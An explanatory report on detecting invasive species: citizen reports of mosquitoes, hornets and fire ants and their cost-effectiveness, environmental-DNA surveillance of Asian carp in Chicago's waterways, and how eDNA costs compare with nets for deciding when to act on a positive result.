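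The French whitefly from the previous section is a clearer case because old photographs turned up. *Incursion Preparedness, Citizen Science and Early Detection of Invasive Insects* reports that the observer posted her pictures on 17 April 2023, the agriculture ministry received the report on 26 May, and the national laboratory confirmed the species on 20 June, about two months after the post. When the ministry publicised the find in July, dozens of residents came forward with sightings of their own, including a photograph from December 2020. The insect had therefore been in the area for at least 28 months before the first report.

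To tell a new arrival from an old one, analysts need to know how hard people were looking before the first report. Mosquito Alert can estimate this because the app samples participants' approximate locations unless they opt out. If a town had hundreds of active users for three summers and none reported a tiger mosquito, a first report in the fourth summer probably reflects a recent arrival. In a town with no earlier users, the same report gives little indication of when the mosquito arrived.

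### Hornets on porches and at beehives

Hornets are even easier to notice than mosquitoes. According to Resources for the Future, the Asian giant hornet (*Vespa mandarinia*, also called the northern giant hornet) on the Washington porch was the first reported in the United States. The find did not reveal where the hornets lived, so state entomologists had to trap live ones, attach radio tags and follow them, which led to a nest in October 2020. They destroyed that nest, then three more in 2021. In December 2024 the state and federal agriculture departments declared the species eradicated from the country.

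The yellow-legged hornet (*Vespa velutina*) catches honeybees in flight at the hive entrance, so beekeepers are likely to notice it. In August 2023 a beekeeper near Savannah, Georgia, reported one, and officials confirmed it as the first found living wild in the United States. Later that year the species was also found in neighbouring South Carolina. In Britain, officials first confirmed the hornet in Gloucestershire in 2016. They destroyed only a handful of nests in each of the next few years, and then 72 in 2023. By the end of 2024 neither country had eradicated it.

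Residents and beekeepers reported both species, but the outcomes differed. The giant hornet had only a few known nests, all in one corner of Washington State. Yellow-legged hornets kept reaching Britain from continental Europe, where they are widespread, so destroying every reported nest could not keep the species out for good. Early reports help most when the agency can trace each one to a nest and few new hornets are arriving.

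### What makes a report more likely

Hester and Cacho (2017), in *The contribution of passive surveillance to invasive species management*, multiply the probabilities that the pest is present, that someone notices it, and that this person reports it. They cite what they believe to be the only published estimates of how often the public finds a pest, from the programme against red imported fire ants (*Solenopsis invicta*) around Brisbane, in Queensland. The chance that the public would find a given infestation was 2% a month in urban areas and 1% in rural ones. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of finding it within a year would be about 22% in urban areas and 11% in rural ones. The chance would reach 50% after nearly three years in urban areas and almost six in rural ones. The estimates combine periods before and after the agency's publicity, so they do not show how much the publicity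 helped.

The lower rural figure fits the smaller number of people there to notice an ant. Similarly, in most years the Spanish municipalities with new tiger mosquito records were more densely populated than others in the same province, though this is partly because the mosquito breeds in man-made containers and travels with people. Only 30% of Spanish municipalities have sent Mosquito Alert any picture of an adult mosquito, and in the rest a lack of reports is almost no evidence that the species is absent. Reports also depend on who has access to the land, as the American finds on private land suggested.

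How soon people report a pest also depends on how noticeable it is. People notice fire ants because they sting, and tiger mosquitoes because they bite by day. The Japanese bush mosquito bothers people less, and entomologists have suggested that it takes one to three years after establishment to become noticeable. The French whitefly is so small that people rarely notice it until it damages their plants.

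Publicity makes people more likely to report what they see. In Galicia, where officials promoted the app after the 2023 find, residents sent 2,468 mosquito reports by the end of 2024. Of these, 776 showed tiger mosquitoes and led to verified finds in six municipalities. Queensland offered A$500 for reports of new fire ant nests in 2008. Hester thinks rewards help most when public interest is starting to fade (quoted in Burdon 2017, *people power invaluable in stamping out invasive ants*). The effect of a single event seems to be local and short-lived. In Brisbane, public finds in 2008 appeared to become less common beyond about 4 km from the previous year's events, but the data were too variable for the pattern to be statistically significant. Half of Mosquito Alert's participants in 2014 and 2015 were active for 12 days or fewer, and participants were most likely to report just after they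 registered, so a scheme like this has to keep recruiting.

There is less evidence on how accurately volunteers identify what they find. In the English oak trial from the first section, people differed widely even after training. Mosquito Alert depends less on individual skill because users submit only a photograph and answers to a few questions about the insect's stripes, and experts make the identification. The 47% sensitivity covers the whole reporting process, including towns where nobody had the app, so it does not measure how well users recognise a tiger mosquito.

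### Sorting true reports from false ones

Agencies usually have to handle many false reports for each true one. Over three years, only 2% of the public's calls to New Zealand's pest hotline led to a confirmed find, but those calls produced 49% of the country's detections of new exotic organisms. In the Brisbane fire ant programme, the share of public reports that were true rose from 1.1% to 6.1% over ten years. Better public knowledge and an increase in the number of nests may each explain some of the rise.

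Mosquito Alert has a better ratio: of 56,886 reports of adult mosquitoes from Spain, 18,398, or about one in three, showed a tiger mosquito. Entomologists can also reject a photograph in moments, whereas a phone call about an ant may require a site visit. But many of the pictures came from towns where the tiger mosquito was already common, so the ratio for a species new to a country would be worse. In Taiwan, *Establishment and Social Impacts of the Red Imported Fire Ant* found that only 5.74% of 34,131 records in the national pest register were of other ants. That rate is harder to compare because the register combines hotline reports with the agency's own finds.

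Much of the sorting depends on unpaid experts. The entomologist who recognised the French whitefly was a volunteer on the recording site, and he sought out the observer to check her report 19 days after the pictures were posted. The site has few experts on some insect groups, such as aphids, so a report of a quarantine pest could go unchecked for a long time.

### Where the fire ant estimate comes from

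The Queensland estimate of a $60 return on each $1 of public engagement comes from Cacho, Reeve and colleagues' 2012 report for an Australian research centre on biosecurity risk, *Valuing community engagement in biosecurity surveillance*. They estimated what it would have cost to find all the fire ant colonies recorded around Brisbane from 2006 to 2010 without public reports. They used a model to map where ants were most likely to be, then simulated teams searching those areas. At A$400 per hectare, the extra searching would have cost A$52 million a year.

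The programme spent about A$860,000 a year on engagement, and dividing A$52 million by that amount gives the return of A$60 per dollar. The abstract of the 2012 report gives a return of A$52 million per A$1 million spent, and *Citizen science*, a summary by CEBRA, the research centre's successor, also uses 52. *Incorporating passive surveillance into invasive-species management programmes*, conference slides by Cacho and Hester (2016), uses 60. The difference between 52 and 60 is small compared with the effect of the assumptions.

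At A$400 per hectare, A$52 million pays for searching 130,000 hectares a year. Hester and Cacho's maps show that searching 80,000 hectares, for A$32 million, would have been enough to find 90% to 95% of the colonies. On those figures, about two fifths of the saving comes from finding the remaining colonies, and an agency that accepted missing them would get a return of about 37 to one. The return is proportional to the search cost, so a method at A$100 per hectare would lower the original ratio to 15 to one.

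Queensland also probably would not have paid for this searching. In 2017 Australian governments agreed to spend almost A$400 million on the whole eradication programme over ten years, or about A$40 million a year. The modelled search alone would have cost more than that. Without public reports, the agency would probably have missed many colonies. The value of the reports would then be the damage and extra treatment they prevented, which the estimate does not measure.

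In the model, every public report is also treated as a result of engagement. Burdon quotes Cacho as saying that the reports "would not have occurred without effective community engagement". But Burdon notes in the same article that a member of the public first led officials to Queensland's fire ants, before any programme publicised them. People who are stung in their own garden have a reason to call, so some reports would surely have come anyway, though nobody has measured how many.

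The A$860,000 engagement budget does not appear to include the cost of checking false reports, but that cost matters less to a budget holder than diminishing returns. Suppose that residents make 200 true finds a year, that 6.1% of reports are true, and that each report costs A$100 to check. The agency would handle about 3,300 reports for about A$330,000, and the return would fall from 60 to about 44. The figure of 60 is an average over all the money spent, so it does not show what the next A$1 million would achieve.

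Even after these corrections, public engagement looks like a cheaper way than ground searching to find a known, conspicuous pest in a populated area. A model for another stinging species, the electric ant, supports this. *Public participation required for the broad-scale eradication of electric ants from Queensland* found that sniffer dogs and lures were good at detecting ants but covered about 0.02% of the area, while public reports and checks at green-waste sites covered more than 29%. Extending the dog and lure surveys raised the cost without bringing eradication sooner. The cheapest strategy left those surveys unchanged and increased public engagement and green-waste checks.

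The fire ant calculation covers only colonies that someone found. In June 2007, midway through the study period, the programme discovered fire ants at Amberley, outside the area it was managing. *Delimiting a species’ geographic range using posterior sampling and computational geometry* describes them as the result of an invasion that had long been spreading undetected. By 2023–24, according to the Queensland Audit Office, fire ants had spread over more than 700,000 hectares and experts disagreed about whether eradication was still feasible. The auditors attributed part of the spread to delays in funding and treatment. In the Queensland Government's *Queensland further extinguishing fire ant numbers* (July 2026), the state's primary industries minister claimed an average fall of 86% in fire ants on larger land parcels. A fall on treated land would not show whether the ants had stopped spreading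 into places with few people to report them.

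## Carp DNA in the Chicago waterways

Public reports, which revealed tiger mosquitoes and hornets, are of little help in a ship canal, where few people see a rare fish. The bighead carp (*Hypophthalmichthys nobilis*) and the silver carp (*H. molitrix*) are large Asian fish that Americans imported in the 1970s to control algae in fish ponds and wastewater lagoons. They escaped and spread through the Mississippi basin, where they outcompete native fish for plankton. The Illinois River, a tributary of the Mississippi, connects to Lake Michigan through the Chicago Sanitary and Ship Canal, which engineers dug in the 1890s to carry the city's sewage away from the lake. About 37 miles from the lake, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers runs electric barriers to turn the carp back. To find out whether any have got past, state and federal agencies have tested the water on the lake side for carp DNA since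 2009.

### How carp DNA enters the water and breaks down

Carp release DNA in faeces, urine, eggs and sperm, and dead carp keep releasing it as they rot. Three federal agencies ran the Environmental DNA Calibration Study (ECALS) to find out what DNA in the canal could mean. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Environmental DNA Calibration Study Interim Technical Review Report* (2014) describes experiments in which the agencies' scientists kept carp in tanks and measured the DNA in the water. Tanks with more fish contained more DNA, while water temperature had no detectable effect on the shedding rate. Fed fish shed roughly ten times as much DNA as unfed fish, so the same number of fish can leave very different amounts, although the difference was statistically significant in only two of the four experiments. The extra DNA probably came from gut cells in the faeces.

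To measure how quickly the DNA breaks down, the scientists mixed waste from the filters of carp tanks with water in small tubes and counted the remaining copies over the following weeks. Most of the DNA disappeared within days, and it disappeared faster in water that was warmer, more alkaline or richer in bacteria. But in every trial, including one that ran for 91 days, PCR could still detect some at the end. The scientists warned that DNA in a river may break down at a very different rate from DNA in a tube. DNA can also stick to sediment and come loose later, though they thought this would add little to a water sample unless the water was cloudy.

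Some DNA can remain for weeks after a fish has left, and currents carry it downstream. The canal normally flows away from the lake, so DNA from the dense carp populations below the barriers should not drift to the sampling sites. Experts at a 2011 workshop judged that occasional flow reversals would matter only within about half a mile of the barriers. Strong flows dilute the DNA, so a survey is less likely to detect a fish when the river is high.

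### From the bottle to a confirmed positive

From 2011 to 2014, sampling crews filled two-litre bottles just below the surface and put them on ice. Within 16 hours, staff passed the water through a glass-fibre filter fine enough to trap cells and small particles, packed the filter in dry ice and shipped it to a laboratory. Technicians extracted the DNA and dissolved it in 100 microlitres of water, about two drops.

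The technicians then took eight one-microlitre portions and ran a separate PCR on each. Every reaction contained *primers*, short pieces of DNA that attach to either end of the stretch to be copied, known as the *marker*. They ran the products through a gel, where enough copies show up as a glowing band. If any of the eight reactions produced a band, they sequenced the strongest one, which means reading its genetic letters in order. The water sample counted as positive only if at least 95% of the letters matched a known carp sequence.

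Sequencing protects against primers that copy DNA from another fish. This is a real risk, because most of the new markers ECALS designed also picked up at least one other species in early trials. It does not protect against contamination, because the stray DNA does come from a carp. In 2012, Army Corps staff rinsed used fishing nets in tubs of distilled water to see how much carp DNA came off. Several control samples taken from the tubs before the rinsing also tested positive, probably because of DNA on clothing or on tubs that staff had not fully cleaned. Survey crews therefore collect *field blanks*, control samples that should contain no carp DNA, alongside their survey samples.

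### What a survey can detect

*Modeling the Sensitivity of Field Surveys for Detection of Environmental DNA (eDNA)* (Schultz and Lance, 2015) calculates how often this procedure would miss carp DNA that was in the water. Its model tracks copies of the DNA marker through each step of the procedure. "Sensitivity" here means the probability of detecting the marker, not the probability of detecting a fish.

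Suppose the water contains *C* copies per litre, the bottle holds *V* litres, and the filter and extraction together recover a fraction *r* of the copies. If the technicians dissolve the DNA in *E* microlitres and put one microlitre into each reaction, the average number of copies per reaction is

*m* = *C* × *V* × *r* / *E*.

The actual number varies by chance. If the copies are scattered at random and the extract is well mixed, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that a reaction receives exactly *n* copies is

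P(*n*) = *m*^*n* × e^(−*m*) / *n*!.

A reaction with only a few copies may not produce a visible band, and a faint band may not yield a readable sequence. Schultz and Lance diluted carp DNA in steps and recorded how often each stage worked. They then fitted curves to the results. The probability of a visible band with *n* copies is

*B*(*n*) = 1/(*β*^*α* Γ(*α*)) × ∫ *x*^(*α*−1) e^(−*x*/*β*) d*x*, with the integral running from 0 to *n*.

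This is a cumulative gamma distribution, which rises from 0 as the number of copies grows. The constants *α* and *β* set its shape, and Γ(*α*) scales it to level off at 1. For the bighead marker, *α* is 1.885 and *β* is 1.486. For the silver marker, they are 2.092 and 2.238. The probability of a successful sequence, *S*(*n*), has the same form with different constants. Two copies of the bighead marker give a visible band 43% of the time and three copies 63% of the time, while it takes four copies of the silver marker to reach 50%.

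The probability that one reaction gives a confirmed positive is the sum over every possible number of copies:

*R* = Σ P(*n*) × *B*(*n*) × *S*(*n*).

With *k* reactions per water sample and *N* water samples per survey, the formula for repeated looks then applies twice:

probability that a sample tests positive: *A* = 1 − (1 − *R*)^*k*

probability that the survey finds the marker: *D* = 1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*.

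The recovery fraction is the least certain input. Schultz and Lance varied it between 0 and 30%, centred on 15%, because that was the consensus among the staff who analysed the Chicago samples. Published measurements are similar, with an average of 11% in one study and a range of 1.4% to 28.3% for four commercial kits in another. Schultz and Lance simulated the whole process 50,000 times for each concentration.

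### Where the copies go

If water contains 100 copies of carp DNA per litre, a two-litre bottle contains 200 on average. At 15% recovery, 30 of them reach the 100 microlitres of extract, so a one-microlitre reaction receives 0.3 copies on average. The probability that it receives none is e^(−0.3), or 74%. Another 22% of reactions receive one copy, and only about 4% receive more.

The eight reactions together use 8% of the extract, so about 2.4 of the 200 copies in the bottle go into a PCR. According to the fitted curves, one copy of the bighead marker produces a band about 17% of the time and is enough for a successful sequence about 4% of the time. A reaction that contains one copy therefore gives a confirmed positive less than 1% of the time. With recovery fixed at 15%, a survey of ten bottles would find the bighead marker at this concentration about 20% of the time and the silver marker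 about 70% of the time.

Schultz and Lance found that ten two-litre samples give a 95% probability of detection when the water contains at least 789 copies per litre of the bighead marker or 322 of the silver marker. The bighead test is less sensitive mainly because one of its primers binds weakly at the reaction temperature and both tend to stick to themselves instead of to the carp's DNA.

Adding a third litre to each bottle helps more than adding an eleventh bottle or a ninth reaction per bottle. The extra litre puts 50% more copies of the target DNA into every reaction, while the extra bottle adds 10% more reactions and the extra reaction per bottle adds 12.5%. The chance of a confirmed positive also rises faster than the number of copies, because both the gel and the sequencing work poorly with a single copy. A roughly eightfold increase in concentration, from 100 to 789 copies per litre,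 raises the share of reactions that confirm the bighead marker from about 0.3% to about 5%.

In the model, detection depends on the number of DNA copies in a sample, whether they come from a higher concentration or a larger volume. Taking three-litre samples instead of two-litre ones therefore lowers the detectable concentrations by a third, to 530 copies per litre for bighead carp and 215 for silver carp. Collecting 50 two-litre samples instead of ten lowers them to 342 and 143, but takes 100 litres of water. By the same reasoning, ten samples of about 4.6 litres would do as well with less than half the water.

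Large samples of muddy or algae-filled water are hard to filter. Schultz and Lance suggest combining the DNA from several small samples into one tube of extract, which might achieve the same gain at a lower cost. The model also assumes that DNA copies are spread evenly through the water. If they clump, as the variable results from the carp tanks suggest, more bottles will contain none, and taking many samples matters more than the model predicts. It also ignores substances in the water that interfere with PCR. Clumping and interference both make a real survey less sensitive than calculated.

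Nobody knew the concentration of carp DNA in the canal when the surveys began, so a negative survey from this period meant only that it was probably below a few hundred copies per litre. A few fish in a large waterway could easily leave less than that.

### Positives without a catch

The first positive samples from the lake side of the barriers came in 2009 and led agencies to draw up a monitoring plan. According to *ECALS Milestone Report* (Schultz, Lance and colleagues, 2013), crews sampled the water at and above the barriers 68 times between 2009 and 2012. They found bighead carp DNA in 43 of 5,522 samples (0.8%) and silver carp DNA in 236 of 5,503 (4.3%). The silver carp test works at less than half the concentration that the bighead test needs, so the difference does not prove that silver carp were more common.

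If a site tested positive in two or more consecutive surveys, fisheries managers could order a rapid response with nets, poison or electrofishing boats, which stun fish with an electric current so that crews can scoop them up. Between 2010 and 2012 the agencies carried out eleven responses, which took an estimated 11,330 hours of work in total. None of them caught a bighead or silver carp, and nobody was sure how to interpret the positives, so in 2013 the agencies stopped using DNA to trigger responses.

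Routine fishing did catch one. In June 2010, commercial fishers working in Lake Calumet, near the Lake Michigan end of the system, netted a bighead carp that weighed 8.9 kg. The later record comes from the Invasive Carp Regional Coordinating Committee (ICRCC), which coordinates the state and federal effort. The ICRCC's *2025 Interim Summary Report* lists the following finds above the barriers through 2025:

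| Date | Find | Place |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | One live bighead carp | Lake Calumet |
| June 2017 | One live silver carp | Little Calumet River |
| 2018 | One dead silver carp | Bank of the Cal-Sag Channel |
| August 2022 | One live silver carp | Lake Calumet |
| 2022 | One dead silver carp | Bank of the Calumet River |

Commercial fishers' nets caught the 2010 and 2017 fish, and the 2017 catch set off a rapid response by several agencies. The live fish in 2022 was found outside the regular monitoring. A live carp above the barriers may not have swum past them, since people have also moved carp by accident. Schultz and colleagues note that adult carp are occasionally found in landlocked ponds around Chicago, apparently because suppliers stocked the ponds with young fish that included some carp.

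### Other ways for carp DNA to arrive

ECALS tested whether carp DNA could reach the Chicago waterways without a live carp, for example through fish-eating birds. Scientists fed silver carp to captive eagles, pelicans and cormorants and still found carp DNA in their droppings about a week later. The DNA in droppings lasted 30 days on metal sheets used to simulate a barge deck, even though the metal sometimes exceeded 60°C. The team also swabbed 30 wild cormorants and found carp DNA on 14 of the 15 from a colony near the carp's spawning grounds on the Illinois River, and on 7 of the 15 from a colony in the Chicago area. Satellite tags showed that the birds could easily fly between the two areas, but the tracks did not show where the Chicago birds had eaten carp.

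Barges can also carry carp DNA past the barriers. Biologists had seen dead carp on decks upstream of the barriers, with slime running down to the waterline. In the trials, carcasses and slime still gave off detectable DNA after 18 days. Signs at two locks now remind crews to clear fish off their vessels before going upstream.

Carp DNA also gets into the sewers. Chicago fish markets sell carp on ice, and some of the meltwater runs into street drains. The team showed that DNA from this ice can travel through a storm sewer. Before adding any carp DNA themselves, they flushed water through the sewer and found silver carp DNA in it, so another source had already put it there. Nobody has measured how much carp DNA reaches the canal this way.

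Fishing gear carried the most carp DNA. Of 16 swab samples from commercial and government boats, 14 had silver carp DNA and 11 had bighead carp DNA. One of the boats had just travelled 9.5 miles through water thought to contain no live carp. Five nets fresh from a carp-filled stretch of the Illinois River each held at least two billion copies of the silver carp DNA marker, by a very rough estimate. If all the copies washed off, one net could raise 20 million litres of water, about eight Olympic swimming pools, to as much as 100 copies per litre. After five months in storage, each net still held more than a million copies. The agencies had hired commercial fishers to look for carp above the barriers and remove them below, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers acknowledged that nets could have carried a lot of DNA across before the rules changed. Searches that followed one positive result may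 therefore have caused later ones.

These trials show that DNA can travel without a live fish, but not how much of the DNA in the canal arrived that way. The researchers could not say whether birds contributed more than boats, and they set out to build a model to estimate the probability of each source. Fertiliser looked like a less likely source because two brands that probably contained carp showed no detectable DNA, although the laboratory could test only a few millilitres of each.

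### A few hidden fish, or DNA without fish

The positive DNA tests could come from a few carp that nets seldom catch, or they could be false positives from DNA that arrived without a live fish.

The live catches show that individual carp do sometimes get into the waterways, and conventional fishing is a poor way to detect them. From 2010 to 2025, crews spent about 50,800 hours on the regular surveys above the barriers and caught 633,384 fish, including two of the target carp, both in nets. More than 2,000 hours of electrofishing caught none. The gear probably misses many other large fish too. Over the same 16 years, the agencies removed only 71 grass carp, another Asian species, from the waters above the barriers, but poison killed an estimated 43 in one 2.6-mile stretch in May 2010.

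That poisoning is the best available comparison between DNA and actual fish. Repeated DNA positives led the agencies to treat the Little Calumet River with rotenone, a fish poison, and count the bodies. Mahon, Jerde and colleagues (2013), in *Validation of eDNA Surveillance Sensitivity for Detection of Asian Carps*, set the counts against water samples from the preceding two months:

| Fish | Samples positive in spring 2010 | Bodies recovered (estimated killed) |
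|---|---|---|
| Common carp and goldfish | 84% | 5,711 (13,081) |
| Grass carp | 52% | 21 (43) |
| Silver carp | 1 of 124 | 0 |
| Bighead carp | None | 0 |
| Black carp | None | 0 |

Common carp, goldfish and their hybrids share one row because a single marker detects them all. The proportion of positive samples rose with the number of fish, and a few dozen grass carp were enough to make half of the samples positive. If each grass carp contributed equally, one fish in the stretch would make a little under 2% of samples positive. Silver carp live differently and are detected with a different marker, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that one or two fish per stretch would produce about the positive rates seen in Chicago.

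The only sample that tested positive for silver carp DNA was one of 47 taken on 30 March. Tests found none in 31 samples from 15 April or in 46 from 20 May, the day of the poisoning. Bighead carp DNA was present in the same stretch in 2009 but absent in 2010. Mahon and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the fish had been there earlier and moved on. They also argue that birds and barges were not an important source of the DNA, because if they had been, some should have been in the water on the day of the poisoning even without any carp there.

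The evidence from that day is limited. If DNA from other sources turned 4.3% of samples positive, the overall rate for silver carp from 2009 to 2012, all 46 samples would still be negative about 13% of the time. At the March rate of one in 47, this would happen about 37% of the time. The absence of silver carp bodies isn't conclusive either, because crews recovered only about half of the grass carp they estimated had died and could have missed a lone silver carp. The comparison shows that the stretch held no sizeable population that day, but it doesn't show whether the DNA came from a fish that had left or never came from a live fish there.

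The evidence against a breeding population is stronger. Since 2010, crews have examined 149,493 young gizzard shad, a native fish, in case any were young carp, and found no carp among them. Annual surveys still find little or no carp DNA, whereas a growing population would produce rising amounts. The ICRCC attributes the low background level of DNA to several sources other than live fish. It treats the steady rate and the rare catches as support for its assumption that no self-sustaining population lives above the barriers. This evidence doesn't rule out an occasional stray carp, so both explanations for the positives, live fish and other sources of DNA, may be true at different times.

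### The record in 2025 and 2026

The latest published DNA results are from 2025. In spring and autumn, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service sampled Lake Calumet, a marina on the Little Calumet River and the Grand Calumet River before the conventional fishing. Each round comprised 472 samples, excluding field blanks. In both rounds, 1.0% of samples were positive in Lake Calumet and at the marina, which implies three positives among 300 samples in the lake and one among 100 at the marina in each round. No samples from the Grand Calumet were positive. These rates cannot be compared directly with those from 2009 to 2012, because the published results now include a third marker, which cannot tell the two carp species apart, and crews now sample a few chosen places.

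The service also took 100 samples in spring from Powderhorn Lake, its control site, and all were negative. This is weak evidence about the background rate, since a site with a true rate of 1% would give 100 negatives about 37% of the time. A steady background rate also makes a new arrival harder to detect. If three positives in 300 samples are normal for Lake Calumet, chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so a doubling would be weak evidence of a change. Managers would need many more samples to recognise one, or a reason to connect the positives with a fish.

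The 2025 fishing surveys used 140 hours of electrofishing, 155 km of gill net and four hauls of a large seine net. They caught 43,002 fish, none of them bighead or silver carp. In May 2026, U.S. Army Corps of Engineers crews electrofished ten sites a day in Lake Calumet for four days and again found neither species, according to the agency's *USACE Chicago Crews Conduct Electrofishing Survey on Lake Calumet* (2026). The crews' work was only one agency's share of the spring survey. The article puts the front of the established population about 47 miles from Lake Michigan, ten miles short of the barriers.

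On 14 August 2026, crews on a routine survey caught several hundred silver carp 4 to 6 inches long in the Marseilles Pool of the Illinois River, about 80 miles downstream of Lake Michigan. They were the first carp this small found so far upriver since monitoring began in 2010, writes Steele (2026) in *Young silver carp found in the Marseilles Pool of the Illinois River*. Adults had lived there for years, but the 2025 surveys found no young ones. According to Outdoor News' *Young carp found farther north in Illinois River* (2026), the fish were young enough to indicate that silver carp are breeding in the upper river, not only swimming up from populations below. The agencies increased their monitoring in response.

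The young carp were well below the barriers, so finding them does not mean that any have got through. But if silver carp now breed regularly in the upper river, more of them may reach the barriers, and there will be more carp nearby whose DNA birds and boats can pick up. Either could raise the share of positive samples in Chicago, and a water test alone could not show which was the cause.

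## The cost of DNA surveys and the decision to act on a positive

Managers of the Canning River in Perth, Western Australia, faced a smaller version of the Chicago problem. The pearl cichlid (*Geophagus brasiliensis*), an aggressive aquarium fish from Brazil, has invaded the river. Netting surveys suggested that it was moving upstream but had not yet passed a weir about midway along the 110 km channel. The weir could contain the fish only if none had already crossed, and nets often miss scarce fish. Morris, Beesley and colleagues therefore compared nets with two kinds of DNA sampling. *Monitoring the invasion front of an alien freshwater fish* (2023), a conference poster, reports early results, and *Active eDNA Is More Cost-Effective Than Fyke Nets or Passive eDNA Collection* (2024) adds the costs.

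### Three methods in one river

In *active* eDNA sampling, a crew pumps water through a filter. In *passive* sampling, the crew leaves a filter or similar material in the river and later collects it with any DNA that has stuck to it. A fyke net is a long net on hoops that fish swim into and rarely leave.

The team analysed surveys from 2015 and 2021 with an *occupancy model*, which estimates both the probability that a site holds the species and the probability that a single sample or net detects it if it is present. Repeated sampling at each site makes this possible, because if two of five nets catch a cichlid, the other three must have missed it.

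The formula for repeated looks then gives the number of replicates a site needs. If one replicate detects the fish with probability *p*, the number that gives a 95% chance of at least one detection is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up. Multiplying *n* by the price of a replicate gives the cost of surveying one site.

Active sampling detected the cichlid considerably better than the other methods and was the cheapest way to exceed 95% detection. Fyke nets were a close second and passive sampling a very distant third. The cichlid was present above the weir, and its distribution showed no sign of change between 2015 and 2021, so it may have crossed unnoticed before the first survey.

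A method with expensive samples can still be the cheapest overall, as these invented figures show:

| Method | Chance that one replicate detects the fish | Replicates for 95% | Price per replicate | Cost per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active eDNA | 0.6 | 4 | $150 | $600 |
| Fyke net | 0.4 | 6 | $110 | $660 |
| Passive eDNA | 0.1 | 29 | $60 | $1,740 |

In this example, a 10% rise in the price of a filtered sample would eliminate its cost advantage over the nets. A lower target would make little difference to the comparison, because it reduces every method's sample number by the same proportion, apart from rounding. The early results from the Canning used a 90% target, and the methods ranked in the same order.

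Changes in price or detection probability could alter the ranking. Fyke nets need two visits, one to set them and one to empty them, so they become less competitive where travel is expensive. They become more competitive where the nearest laboratory charges a lot or managers want a captured fish as proof. Passive sampling depends on water moving past the collector. In *Fishy Business*, Stevens, Hyde and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, also preferred active sampling for fresh water with low flow. In temperate seas, *Passive eDNA collection enhances aquatic biodiversity analysis* found that submerged membranes detected fish as effectively as filtering did.

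### Where nets are cheaper, and where they are not

*Monitoring a keystone species (Alosa pseudoharengus) with environmental effects* found that DNA sampling was the least cost-efficient of three ways to detect alewives, small herring-like fish that change the food web of the lakes they live in. The other two were a purse seine, which closes around a school of fish, and a plankton net. Taking ten DNA samples from each of 100 lakes would cost about 15 times as much in consumables as sampling with either net. DNA had the lowest start-up cost because a team can send its samples to a commercial laboratory, but every extra sample adds to the cost, while a net can be reused. The DNA samples also detected alewives relatively poorly.

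Alewives eat the larger crustaceans in plankton, so a lake where the crustaceans are small on average probably holds alewives. Sampling with a plankton net is therefore a cheap way to check for an established population without catching any fish. A few newly arrived fish would hardly change the plankton, so the method would not make first detection cheaper.

For zebra and quagga mussels (*Dreissena*), DNA sampling has the advantage. Their larvae drift for several weeks before they settle, and biologists look for them by towing a fine net and checking the catch under a microscope. When mussels are rare, detecting them with 95% confidence takes 74 to 149 tows but only 2 to 30 DNA samples, according to Hutchins, Sepulveda and Birch (2023), in *Invasive species eDNA Biomonitoring Research → Operation*. By the formula above, one tow finds the mussels 2% to 4% of the time, and one DNA sample finds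 them 10% to 78% of the time. Even with the figures least favourable to DNA, 74 tows against 30 samples, DNA sampling would be cheaper if each sample cost twice as much as a tow. The two ranges come from different studies, though, so differences in how many mussels each lake held may explain some of the gap.

The number of samples needed also varies widely between waters. The study *Optimal sample type and number vary in small shallow lakes* tested for two introduced fish, European perch and rudd, in three small New Zealand lakes. Reliable detection took at least 30 sediment replicates (five at each of six sites) or 96 water replicates (eight at each of twelve sites). A budget for ten water samples would be far too small for such a lake.

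DNA sampling looks better value when one sample can cover many species. *Metabarcoding* copies a stretch of DNA that many species share, then sequences all the copies and matches them to a reference library. Lafferty (2024), in *Metabarcoding is (usually) more cost effective than seining or qPCR*, compared it with seine nets and a single-species PCR test for detecting tidewater gobies and other estuarine fish, and found that metabarcoding usually cost less for the same result.

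Comparisons of species lists tend to favour DNA too. NESP Landscapes (2026) reports that eDNA detected more species than seine and fyke nets at all 34 floodplain wetlands surveyed in south-eastern Australia, and that the nets never caught 10 of the 20 kinds of fish. Some of those 10 may have lived upstream, with only their DNA reaching the wetland. One of them was the threatened Macquarie perch. *Comparison of traditional and environmental DNA survey methods*, an earlier study of that species with this problem in mind, analysed its DNA results in four ways: accepting every positive, screening out signals below a limit of detection, adding a second survey method, and sequencing the positives. DNA sampling was more sensitive and efficient than gill nets, electrofishing and fyke nets, even with all three combined.

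### Structured decision making

Even an accurate survey is of little use if nobody has decided what to do about a positive. In Chicago, agencies gave up using DNA to trigger responses. Researchers at the US Geological Survey (USGS) have since worked with managers in Utah and Maine on how to settle the response in advance. They used *structured decision making*, which divides a choice into parts that people can discuss separately:

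1. The people responsible agree on the question and their objectives. In the Maine case, as *Skills Check 2 Answers*, a course handout, records, the question was what state agencies and their partners should do within a year, and up to ten years, to protect a lake and stop an invader from reaching other waters.
2. They list the possible actions, including doing nothing.
3. Experts predict how each action would turn out on every objective, both if the invader is present and if it is absent.
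4. The decision makers give each objective a weight.
5. Analysts combine the predictions into a score for each action, then test whether the ranking depends on uncertain inputs or on attitudes to risk.

For an action *a*, with *P*(*s*) for the probability of each possible state of the lake, *w*ᵢ for the weight of objective *i* and *u*ᵢ for the action's score on it, the average score is

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*).

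As an invented example, suppose that a lake tests positive for mussel DNA. Managers give a weight of 0.6 to keeping mussels out of other lakes and 0.4 to avoiding cost and disruption. Experts score each action from 0 to 100. If mussels are present, doing nothing scores 0 on preventing spread, inspecting departing boats scores 80 and treating the lake with pesticide scores 60. If mussels are absent, all three score 100. On cost, doing nothing scores 100, inspections 70 and pesticide 10. The weighted totals are:

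| Action | Mussels present | Mussels absent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 100 |
| Inspect departing boats | 76 | 88 |
| Treat with pesticide | 40 | 64 |

If *p* is the probability that living mussels are present, doing nothing scores 100 − 60*p* on average and inspecting boats scores 88 − 12*p*, so inspection is better once *p* exceeds 0.25. Pesticide is worse than inspection at any value of *p*. The threshold depends strongly on the weights. If managers gave preventing spread a weight of only 0.3, inspection would not be worth starting until *p* reached about 0.88.

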